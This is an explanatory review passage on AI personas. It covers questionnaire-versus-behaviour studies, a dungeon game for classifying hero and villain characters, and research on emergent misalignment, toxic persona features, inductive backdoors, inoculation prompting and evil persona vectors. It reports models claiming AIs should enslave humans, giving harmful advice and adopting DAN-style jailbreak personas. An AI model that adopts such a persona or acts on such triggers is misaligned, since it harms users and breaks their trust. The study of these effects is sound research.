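GPT-4 scored 4.60 out of 5 for hypocrisy when it played a highly hypocritical character. A real hypocrite would have claimed to be honest. The model seems to have described the character accurately instead of answering as the character would, so the score shows that it understood the profile but is little evidence of how it would behave.

Even a sincere answer to a questionnaire may have no effect on conduct. The character loses nothing by rating fairness at 0 and doesn't have to consider how anyone else will respond. The model can also answer by doing little more than paraphrasing the character's profile, whereas in a game or a long task it would have to work out what cruelty implies for a particular choice.

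In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. They gave 12 chatbot models an agreeable persona, had them complete a Big Five questionnaire, and then tested them for sycophancy by counting how often they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's opposing opinion. In a parallel experiment, the persona had strong self-control and the task measured risk-taking. The model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over and was told that some would win points and others would lose them.

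The analysis uses a model's scores to predict whether it had been given the persona. In the result Han and colleagues highlight, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by $e^{3.95}$, or about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and is indistinguishable from no effect. Other wordings of the persona gave similar results, although at least one had a small but significant effect on sycophancy. Self-control was also easy to detect from the questionnaire, but not from the card game.

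Han and colleagues found much the same without assigning personas. Only about 24% of the associations between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. For one large model, Qwen3-235B, 82% of all associations were in the expected direction, clearly above chance. The researchers tested no reasoning models.

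The conclusion that personas have little or inconsistent effect on behaviour is too general. An agreeable character is kind and cooperative, but it won't necessarily abandon its view of a moral dilemma, so some of the models that held firm may have been in character. Persona profiles had large effects in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o stopped cooperating altogether at the lowest level of agreeableness. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) describes changes in the toxicity of what models write, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) describes effects on both safety and general competence. A more cautious conclusion is that a persona changes behaviour when its profile bears fairly directly on the choice, and that researchers can't determine from a questionnaire when this will be the case.

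The obvious next experiment would give the same hero and villain both a moral questionnaire and a task. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published one with explicitly good and evil characters. The questions would have to match the task closely. If the task is the scene in which a shopkeeper hands over too much change, the questionnaire should ask whether it is wrong to keep money received by mistake, since a general rating of fairness could fit either keeping or returning it. The two parts should also run in separate conversations, because questionnaire answers that condemn theft may lead the model to return the money for consistency.

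### Cheap comparisons and familiar questions

Questionnaires are best for comparing how much different personas change a model's statements. If a villain's profile produces the same harm ratings as no persona, the researcher knows to revise the profile before starting the expensive experiment. For models whose developers reveal the probability of each possible next token, the researcher can calculate the whole distribution of ratings from one request instead of repeating the question ten times. Costa and colleagues compared this method with repeated sampling on several OpenAI models, and the results agreed well.

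Missing answers need the same care as refusals in a game. Costa and colleagues excluded a persona from a model's results if any of the 30 questions never produced a valid rating. This excluded few of their harmless characters. But in a study of villains, if a model refused to answer one question as the cruellest characters, the same rule would exclude the personas most relevant to the study.

The test was probably also in the models' training data. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is public, and so is a large literature on who scores highly on which foundation. A model that plays a traditionalist and gives high ratings to authority may only be reproducing what it learned about how conservatives tend to answer. Han and colleagues play down this problem in their own study because having seen the tests would not by itself make a model's answers and behaviour cohere, and the two plainly didn't.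 That is a reasonable defence of a negative result. But when the answers do fit the persona, as GPT-4's did, familiarity with the test could explain the fit. It could even contribute to the gap that Han and colleagues found, if the standard questionnaires are more familiar to models than the card game is. A researcher can check for this by writing new questions about the same values, in unfamiliar settings, and seeing whether the hero and the villain still differ by as much.

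## Reading the assigned profile back from behaviour

Most persona experiments assign a model a profile and measure the behaviour that follows. Starace and Soule instead tried to infer the profile from the behaviour. They recorded a model playing 36 different characters in a game, then trained other programs to identify the character from each recording. The programs' success rate indicates how much of a profile shows in a character's actions, which matters to anyone hoping to infer an AI system's values by watching it.

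### A dungeon with two kinds of test

Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, played the characters. Each character combined one of the nine Dungeons & Dragons alignments with one of four motives, which were Wealth, Safety, Wanderlust (exploring as much as possible) and Speed (getting out in few moves). The model had to find the exit from a text dungeon, a 10×10 grid of rooms, while staying true to the character's profile.

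The encounters in the dungeon tested alignment. Each was a moral dilemma written for one alignment, and the character could engage with it (the response that suited that alignment), disrupt it or ignore it. The loot tested motives by letting the character take or leave each item. Encounters filled 81% of the rooms and loot filled 15%. Games in the final set-up averaged about 76 decisions. Before each move, the character also asked a question about the room. Nobody answered these questions, but they became part of the recording.

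The prompt was much more explicit about motives than about alignment. For a Wealth character, it included the line "If it has value, you must have it", which is almost an order to pick up treasure. For alignment, it gave only the name and referred the model to the *Player's Handbook* for a definition. A comparison of how well motive and alignment show in behaviour therefore partly reflects how explicitly the prompt described each one.

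### How the game scored consistency

Starace and Soule wanted to study only games in which the model had stayed in character, so they gave every option a number of points for each alignment or motive. They set the points with a procedure based on keywords. For two of the loot items, the points were:

| Item and choice | Wealth | Safety | Wanderlust | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Idol, take | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
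| Golden Idol, leave | 0 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Wheel of Time, take | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Wheel of Time, leave | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

The consistency score for a game is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points for the best choice every time}}$$

and a game had to score at least 0.7 to enter the data. Starace and Soule describe this as behaving in character on at least 70% of the available signal, but partial credit makes the test easier than it sounds. A Wanderlust character should leave the idol and take the wheel, for a total of 15 points. If it takes both, it earns 13 points and scores 0.87, although half of its choices were wrong.

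This filter left 17,400 games. Starace and Soule then removed 4,247 games played while they were still developing the dungeon, along with others that were incomplete or too short, which left 10,338. They never saved the games that scored below 0.7, so all of the results describe compliant runs, and there is no way to tell whether villains failed more often than heroes.

The filter also relies on the same choices that the programs later used to guess the profile. It favours games in which the profile is visible, so the guesses would probably have been less accurate on unfiltered games.

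### What the classifiers recovered

The guessing programs were *classifiers*, which learn from labelled examples to assign labels to new cases. Starace and Soule trained them on 7,232 games, used another 1,547 to choose the settings, and kept the last 1,559 for the final test. The input included the text of the rooms, encounters, loot, chosen actions and questions, along with the character's position and counts of each type of action. It did not include the reasons the characters gave for their actions.

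Starace and Soule compared two main types of classifier, recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network processes a game one step at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compare distant steps directly.

Recurrent networks identified the motive in 98–100% of games, compared with 25% by chance. Alignment was much harder to identify. The recurrent networks were right about 24% of the time and the transformer 34.0%, compared with 11.1% for random guessing among nine alignments. With 1,559 test games, the standard error of the transformer's figure is about 1.2 points, so the transformer clearly did better than chance.

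Starace and Soule call 24% a ceiling for recurrent networks because larger ones did no better. That ceiling, even if real, isn't strong evidence that the order of a character's actions matters, because naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, identified the alignment 24.4% of the time from each game's summary figures alone, in an earlier version of the game with only 25 rooms. The transformer's advantage over the recurrent networks may also be partly due to tuning. An early transformer identified the whole profile in 21.5% of games, compared with 25.0% for the best recurrent network, and even the later version scored only 28.4% for alignment before a search for better settings.

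To identify the whole profile, Starace and Soule combined a recurrent network for the motive with the transformer for the alignment. This system was right in 34.0% of games. Since there are 36 profiles, that is 12.2 times the success rate of random guessing, which sounds far more impressive than the accuracy for alignment alone. The figure is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{0.340}{1/36} \approx \frac{1.00}{1/4} \times \frac{0.340}{1/9} \approx 4 \times 3.06 \approx 12.2$$

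The motive contributes a factor of 4, the largest possible with four options. The alignment contributes a factor of about 3 out of a possible 9. The alignment factor, rather than the combined 12.2, is therefore the relevant figure for whether behaviour reveals a villain.

### The same result in bits

Accuracy is awkward to compare when one question has four possible answers and the other has nine. *Mutual information* puts them on the same footing by measuring how much uncertainty about the true label the classifier's guess removes. If $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{Y}$ is the guess, then

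$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{Y})$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the guess, and $H(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ is the average uncertainty left afterwards, both in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With $n$ equally likely labels, $H(Y) = \log_2 n$, so four motives give 2.00 bits and nine alignments give 3.17.

The classifiers' guesses removed 1.95 of the 2.00 bits of uncertainty about motives (97%) but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits about alignments (16.3%). The remaining 2.65 bits for alignment equal the uncertainty of a choice between $2^{2.65} \approx 6.3$ equally likely alternatives, down from nine.

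The wrong guesses contained some information. If a classifier were right 34% of the time for every alignment and its errors were spread evenly over the other eight, the mutual information would be only about 0.27 bits. The actual figure is nearly twice that because the errors follow a pattern, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Mutual information between the label and the guess is also only a lower limit on how much the behaviour reveals about the label. A better classifier might extract more from the same games. Starace and Soule acknowledge that they can't tell whether the remaining 83.7% is absent from the behaviour or their classifiers missed it. Their transformer had 21.4 million parameters, a few hundred times fewer than the model that played the characters.

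### Why some alignments are easier to recognise

The transformer identified some alignments much more reliably than others. These are the percentages of games it labelled correctly:

| | Lawful | Neutral | Chaotic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 35.9 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| **Neutral** | 23.2 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| **Evil** | 41.6 | 28.0 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| **Average** | 33.6 | 29.2 | 39.2 | 34.0 |

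Starace and Soule give the average for the three chaotic alignments as 29.2, but their figures average 39.2. The printed value appears to be a mistaken repeat of the average for the alignments between lawful and chaotic. By the correct average, chaotic characters were easier to recognise than lawful ones or those in between, but only because Chaotic Evil was so easy to recognise.

Starace and Soule attribute the higher accuracy for evil characters to the fact that more kinds of character have a reason to help than to harm. A paladin may help a traveller out of duty, an altruist out of compassion, a judge because a rule requires it and a neutral character to keep a balance. Far fewer characters have a reason to betray the traveller. They connect this to the distinction in moral philosophy between duties not to do specific things, such as deceive or betray, and duties to benefit others, which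 a person can fulfil in many ways.

Bayes' rule shows why this makes evil easier to spot. Suppose that good, neutral and evil characters are equally common, and that in a certain scene they help or betray a traveller with these invented probabilities:

| | Help | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| **Neutral** | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Evil** | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An observer who sees one act of help or betrayal should then conclude

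$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{help}) = \frac{0.90}{0.90+0.70+0.20} = 0.50$$

$$P(\text{evil} \mid \text{betray}) = \frac{0.60}{0.05+0.10+0.60} = 0.80$$

The good character is the more predictable of the two, since it helps 90% of the time, but helping reveals less about the assigned profile because neutral characters also help.

This account doesn't fit the detailed results very well, though it is reasonable for evil in general. The evil alignments average 12.5 points higher than the good ones. Lawful Evil is 5.7 points above Lawful Good, Neutral Evil is 2.4 above Neutral Good, and Chaotic Evil is 29.4 above Chaotic Good. With about 170 test games for each alignment, the two smaller gaps could be due to chance. The evidence that evil is easier to detect therefore comes mostly from Chaotic Evil.

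Accuracy also seems to depend on whether an alignment is at a corner of the grid or in the middle of an edge, although Starace and Soule state that it doesn't. In their results, all four corners, which are extreme on both axes, have higher accuracy than all four edges, which are neutral on one. The averages are 41.7% and 26.2%, a bigger difference than the one between evil and good. A Lawful Evil character can reveal itself through its respect for rules as well as its cruelty, while a Neutral Evil character has only the cruelty.

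### Doubtful cases become True Neutral

True Neutral, the centre of the alignment grid, was the correct label for 11% of the test games, but the transformer chose it for 16% and was right in only 23% of those. It gave the label to 22% of Chaotic Neutral, 21% of Lawful Neutral, 18% of Neutral Good and 17% of Chaotic Good games. Those shares are about twice what they would be if the errors had been spread evenly across the wrong labels.

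The classifier must give every game a label, even when the character has done nothing distinctive. Such a game looks most like the average of all the others, and True Neutral is the label for an average character. The 33.9% accuracy for True Neutral is therefore slightly inflated, because the transformer labelled some of those games correctly only by predicting True Neutral so often.

Some of the confusion probably comes from the scoring rather than the classifier. Closely related alignments could receive identical points for an encounter, and each encounter had only three kinds of response to cover nine alignments. If helping a prisoner earns the same points for Neutral Good and Chaotic Good, a model can play both parts perfectly and make the same choice. A useful baseline would score each game against all nine sets of points and choose the alignment with the highest consistency. If that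 also failed, the dungeon itself could not separate the alignments. Starace and Soule accept that the taxonomy may be partly to blame, since the neutral categories are vague by design.

### Did safety training create the evil signature?

Llama 3.1-8B's safety training might make it play villains in a recognisably restrained way. The classifier could then have learned to detect that restraint instead of villainy.

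One published example makes this a serious possibility. A prison warden offers a Chaotic Evil character a job as his deputy, with power over helpless prisoners. The character reports the abuse to higher authorities, and the game scores this choice 0.9 out of 1 for consistency. In a very similar scene, an officer offers a Lawful Good character power over other travellers. That character exposes the corruption publicly and also scores 0.9.

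The scoring rules may explain such a mark. The score depends on how close the chosen option is to the one designed for the character's profile, regardless of the reason the character gives. An official who abuses his position sounds like an encounter written for Lawful Evil. If so, reporting him would be the disruptive response, and a chaotic character may earn points for undermining an authority. The keyword procedure could also have misjudged the option, and in either case a high score doesn't guarantee that the character behaved like a villain.

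Starace and Soule offer three arguments that the evil signature is real. One is that the classifiers identified motives almost perfectly in evil characters too, which they argue would not have happened if safety training had seriously distorted the villains' behaviour. This is weak evidence because the experiment tested motives separately, through loot. A model that refuses to bully prisoners has no reason to leave a golden idol behind, so a character's greed would remain obvious even if the model had played every villain as a good character.

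Starace and Soule also argue that safety training would have affected all three evil alignments equally, whereas the classifier's accuracy ranged from 28.0% to 59.4%. But there is no reason to expect an equal effect. Chaotic Evil is the most extreme of the three labels, so a safety-trained model might well resist it most, and it is also the alignment that the classifier recognised most easily. The results fit this explanation at least as well as the one Starace and Soule prefer.

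Starace and Soule's remaining argument is that the consistency filter had removed the games in which the model resisted its part, and that they had set the filter before they knew about the evil result. Setting it in advance does protect against choosing a threshold to suit the finding, but it doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong behaviour, and the character who reported the warden got 0.9. Discussing that example, they write that such softened play is widespread in their data and probably comes from safety training, so they can't also rely on the filter to have removed it.

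They don't claim to have settled the matter, and suggest repeating the experiment with a base model or one that has had little safety training. Jun and colleagues' finding that one stage of training almost halved a model's fidelity to immoral characters makes that test more urgent. An easier check would be to count how often each evil character protected people in the existing games, then see whether the classifier recognised the kindest villains more or less easily than the cruel ones. If it recognised the kind ones more easily, the signature would probably be an artefact.

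### What behaviour can reveal in principle

Starace and Soule connect their result to a theorem about *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that an observer generally can't infer a unique reward function from an optimal policy.

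*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two reasons why behaviour does not identify a single reward function. A constant reward function is consistent with every possible behaviour, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any action. Rescaling a reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged. If a thief values gold at 10 and silver at 5, doubling both numbers changes none of the thief's choices.

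Researchers have since described exactly what remains ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function $f$, so that an observer of an agent with true reward function $R^*$ sees $f(R^*)$. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are indistinguishable from that source if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2)$$

Different reward functions can lead to the same policy, so even infinite data may not reveal which one an agent has. If the paladin and the altruist make the same choice in every room, no number of games will distinguish them. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to compute the best policy, since any reward function that leads to it will do, but it matters to someone who wants to know why an agent behaves well.

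However, the theorem doesn't explain why motives were so much easier to identify than alignments. More likely reasons are the explicit motive prompts, the loot designed to separate the motives and the smaller number of options. Starace and Soule write that the theory predicts the difference, but a desire for gold is also a reward function, so the same ambiguity applies to it. The existence of infinitely many reward functions also doesn't mean that nine particular characters must be hard to tell apart. If all nine behaved differently, enough observation would identify each of them.

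The theory is more helpful for designing a better dungeon. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that different kinds of data can remove different ambiguities, and cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. To distinguish a paladin from Robin Hood, for example, the dungeon needs scenes in which the kind action is illegal. A scene with a drowning child wouldn't help, because both would rescue the child.

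Adding more scenes of the same kind is much less useful. When Starace and Soule raised the share of rooms with encounters from 30% to 81%, a recurrent network's accuracy at predicting alignment rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. They report 23.0% accuracy both before and after adding the characters' questions, although they credit the questions with part of the gain.

They also suggest talking to the characters, since researchers have had more success predicting personality from social media posts, where people explain themselves. Conversation might distinguish a dutiful helper from a compassionate one, although a villain can lie about its reasons. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for seeking evidence that can distinguish competing explanations, because two systems may behave identically on almost all ordinary inputs and still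 pursue different objectives. In the dungeon, that would mean choosing encounters in which the nine alignments predict different actions.

### Characters played by other models

Starace and Soule then tested whether classifiers trained on one model's games could read another's. They had three more models play all 36 profiles: Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are similar in size to the original, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Without any retraining, the classifiers identified these percentages of games correctly:

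| Model playing the characters | Alignment | Motive, overall | Safety | Speed | Wanderlust | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 59 | 21 | 64 | 50 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5 | 60 | 6 | 91 | 43 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.4 | 64 | 6 | 44 | 94 | 100 |
| Chance | 11.1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Alignment accuracy fell to chance only for Llama 3.3 70B, although the study's text describes it as falling to chance for all three models. On Qwen and Mistral, the classifier lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Each of these models played up to 1,080 games, so the standard error around chance is roughly 1 percentage point. Qwen's 16.4% is about five standard errors above chance, and Mistral's 21.5%, nearly double the chance rate, is about eleven.

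The classifier failed on Llama 3.3 70B, labelling 99% of the games Lawful Good. Starace and Soule checked for a fault by running games from the original model through the same procedure, and the classifier used all nine labels as usual. They attribute the failure to the larger model's style. Its questions averaged 40.5 words, compared with 14.2 for Llama 3.1-8B, 18.2 for Mistral and 22.8 for Qwen. Among the other three models, alignment accuracy was lower for those with longer questions, which fits this explanation, but three models are too few to show much.

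Another explanation is that Llama 3.3 70B actually played its villains like paladins. A judge model that didn't know which model had played each character rated Llama 3.3 70B's fidelity among the highest. That counts against this explanation, but the judge saw only 12 examples per model. The consistency filter isn't much reassurance either, given the 0.9 score for reporting the warden.

The classifier identified motives almost perfectly on Llama 3.1-8B, but only greed looked the same in every model. It recognised just 6% of the Safety characters played by Mistral or Llama 3.3 70B, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Starace and Soule explain the accuracy on Llama 3.1-8B by saying that motives show directly in behaviour, but if that were so, a cautious character should look cautious whichever model plays it. The classifier had probably learned how one particular model acts and writes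 when told to be careful.

Starace and Soule did not retrain the classifiers on the new models' games, so nobody knows how well the assigned profiles can be identified from those games. Mistral's villains might be as recognisable as Llama's to a classifier trained on Mistral's games. Until someone tests this, a researcher who wants to identify characters played by a new model should first collect labelled games from that model.

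## Creating villain and hero characters by training or steering

Most of the characters described so far existed only in a prompt, and deleting it would have removed them. Researchers can instead create a character by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's parameters, so the character appears in new conversations without any instructions. They can also steer the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to its internal activity while it writes. The character lasts only while they keep adding the vector.

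| Method | How to remove the character | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete the text | No persona, or a neutral one |
| Fine-tuning | Return to the original model, or train again | A copy trained on similar but harmless examples |
| Steering | Stop adding the vector | A random vector |

A trained or steered villain doesn't need to be told to be wicked during the test, so its behaviour isn't simply obedience to a prompt. But there may be no written profile to compare its behaviour with, particularly if the researchers created the villain by accident, as they did in the best-known case.

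### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each reply consisted only of code containing a security flaw, with no mention of the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions.

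They call this *emergent misalignment*, in the AI-safety sense of "misalignment". On a set of selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, a judge model classed 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The questions give a model ample opportunity to answer like a villain, so these figures don't measure how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

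Three control conditions narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become malicious.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad malice. The insecure-code models were nearly the reverse, since they usually still refused such requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become malicious if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

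The last control is the most informative, because the replies are the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent behind the replies matters more than their content. The model seems to have learned to write like someone who adds a security flaw to a stranger's program without mentioning it. Such a person is probably malicious, while someone who supplies a flaw for a lesson is probably a teacher.

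In a further experiment with even less suggestive data, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations included many 666s and 911s. They then deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on 14,927 of these sequences. This copy also gave malicious answers, mostly when the question resembled the training data in format. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o gave almost none.

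The effect doesn't depend on safety training, since a base model trained on insecure code also gave malicious answers, and did so more often than the finished chatbot. The comparison is rough because the base model answered everything in code and the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task. Some of its answers, such as a line of code that displays "join my cult", could count as either insecure code or malice.

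### A toxic persona inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of it on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and these copies became malicious too. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

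Researchers at OpenAI used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a model's internal activity down into *features*. Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training, and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They found ten features that each produced malicious answers when added to the original model. Subtracting these features from the malicious copies reduced such answers.

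The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to persona prompts like DAN that try to get around safety training. The model had this feature before it was fine-tuned on bad advice, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing character rather than creating a new one. A villain is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening the villain makes the training examples easier to predict, but it also makes the model behave like a villain in other ways.

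Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini for giving wrong answers, then read the reasoning that the models wrote before replying. The original model's reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT, while the retrained models' reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or DAN.

"Villain" describes these findings only roughly, though. Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced a comically evil character, so these villains may be as crude as the ones that models play from a prompt. Training on absurdly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, also led to more satirical answers than training on subtly wrong advice, so some of the trained copies may have been more sarcastic than scheming.

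A little further training suppressed the character. Wang and colleagues trained the copy that had learned from insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were malicious. A similar amount of good health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained above their original level.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of malicious answers. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas malicious answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

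### Where the villain comes from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this work on four open models. They steered with about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth of these made the model malicious. The strongest in each model were as follows:

| Model | Strongest feature | Malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
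| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Each figure comes from 240 answers to eight questions and is the highest result across many features and steering strengths, so it is probably a little too high. But luck can't explain much of it, because in the three models where Vetter and colleagues also tried 50 random features, the average best result was 0.2% or less.

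Only the first and last names in the table sound like villains. The Gemma 2 feature made the model prescribe how men and women should behave, which the judge also counted as misaligned. Different models can therefore get the same score by playing quite different characters.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most strongly. They found fan pages about dark characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic or political blogging. The pages are only a stand-in for the models' training data, which is not public.

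Fine-tuning on these pages hardly made the models malicious. Even with the pages tidied and a matching question added to each, the highest rate was 4.6%, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. But training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration produced rates of up to 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model.

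One interpretation the researchers offer is that the model has already learned the villain character, and the synthetic examples teach it to adopt that character as the Assistant's persona. This fits the results, but the researchers can't yet tell whether the effect comes from the question-and-answer format or from some peculiarity of model-written text.

### The Terminator experiment

Training a model to act like a hero can also lead it to act like a related villain. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a follow-up by Betley and others, includes an experiment based on the *Terminator* films. In the first film, a machine travels back to 1984 to kill someone, and in the second, an identical machine protects people. The researchers trained a model on the good Terminator's goals, but when a prompt set the date to 1984, the model adopted the bad Terminator's goals.

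A *backdoor* is a trigger that makes a model behave differently. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger appears in the training data alongside the bad behaviour, as when Betley and Warncke's group trained models to be malicious only if a message contained a certain word. In this experiment, the training data showed only the good character. The model apparently identified him and used information about the films to infer how he would behave in 1984.

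A famous name in a prompt causes a similar problem, but the problem is harder to notice after fine-tuning, because the name may not appear anywhere and a test that uses today's date would show only heroic behavior. Someone who trains a model on a well-known hero should therefore test it in the settings where that hero, or his double, behaves badly. An invented hero would be safer, because the model has no earlier stories about him to recall.

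### Naming the villain during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that labeling the assistant as evil during training can reduce the effect of bad training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. When they tested the model without the prompt, it gave far fewer malicious answers than a copy trained on the same data without the prompt.

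In tests on three datasets, the prompt prevented the trained behaviour from spreading to other subjects. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained replies that showed cheating on a task, and the third contained odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models did learn the narrow behaviour itself, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

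Tan and colleagues showed the same thing in a simpler experiment without villains. They trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples had no prompt, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often in capitals.

Their explanation is that training changes a model only as much as the examples surprise it. Suppose that a model gives a bad reply with probability $p$, and that training on that reply tries to reduce the loss $L = -\ln p$. If $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of the reply, then

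$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

which is how hard the training pushes the model towards the reply. Say that the Assistant would give the bad reply 1% of the time, but 60% of the time after reading that it is evil. (These figures are invented.) The push is then 0.99 without the label and 0.40 with it. Real replies consist of many tokens, so this is a simplification. The remaining push also has a different effect, because it can teach the model to misbehave when it sees the label instead of all the time.

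The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues also tried a prompt about a model whose code often contains a subtle error, and it worked. A very similar prompt that did not mention the error failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that only mentioned being evil.

Even an invented name can be effective in a prompt if the model has learned what the name stands for. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. In later training on Spanish text in capitals, "You are Bob" was about as effective as directly telling the model to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why.

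These experiments are good evidence that a label has its own effect in training, because two copies of a model learn from identical replies and only the one without the label becomes broadly malicious. Although the word "evil" makes a model behave worse while it is in the prompt, including it during training makes the model behave better once the word is gone. In the experiment with number sequences, the researchers deleted the word "evil" before training, and the malice spread. The control in which users asked for insecure code probably works like an inoculation too, since the request gives the model an innocent explanation for the code.

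Inoculation does not remove the villain persona. Various system prompts could still draw malicious answers from the inoculated models, and on rare occasions the models gave such answers without a system prompt. Tan and colleagues tested only training by imitation, not by reward.

### Finding an "evil" direction

Steering needs a vector, and the usual way to get one for a character trait is a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. They called the result a *persona vector*. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the steps:

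1. Write five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt tells the model to be evil and the other tells it not to be.
2. Ask 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 answers.
3. Record the model's internal activity in one layer while it writes each answer, and average it over the answer.
4. Subtract the average for the harmless answers from the average for the evil ones.

If $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activity for evil answers and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for harmless ones, the persona vector and the steered activity are

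$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more evil and a negative one makes it less so. A judge model scores the steered answers from 0 to 100, once for how evil they are and once for coherence.

The coherence score is essential when testing villains. Izawa and colleagues steered two small models towards six traits, and coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it. For every trait except a tendency to make things up, scores on a standard knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the models' answers no longer made sense. A steered villain might therefore choose erratically in a money game because the steering has damaged the model, and a researcher could mistake this for recklessness. Steering only three of the model's *attention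 heads*, the components that pass information between words, did less damage.

A persona vector for evil comes from prompts that contain the word "evil", so it is not clearly a more objective definition than the word itself. It represents whatever the model does when those prompts tell it to be evil. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines the evil persona as one that actively harms or manipulates people through deception and cruelty. In the paper's example, someone has found a neighbour's wallet, and the evil advice is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A cleverer villain might return the money to win the neighbour's trust. The judge would probably give that answer a low score for evil, and the method discards low-scoring answers, so this kind of villain would not influence the vector.

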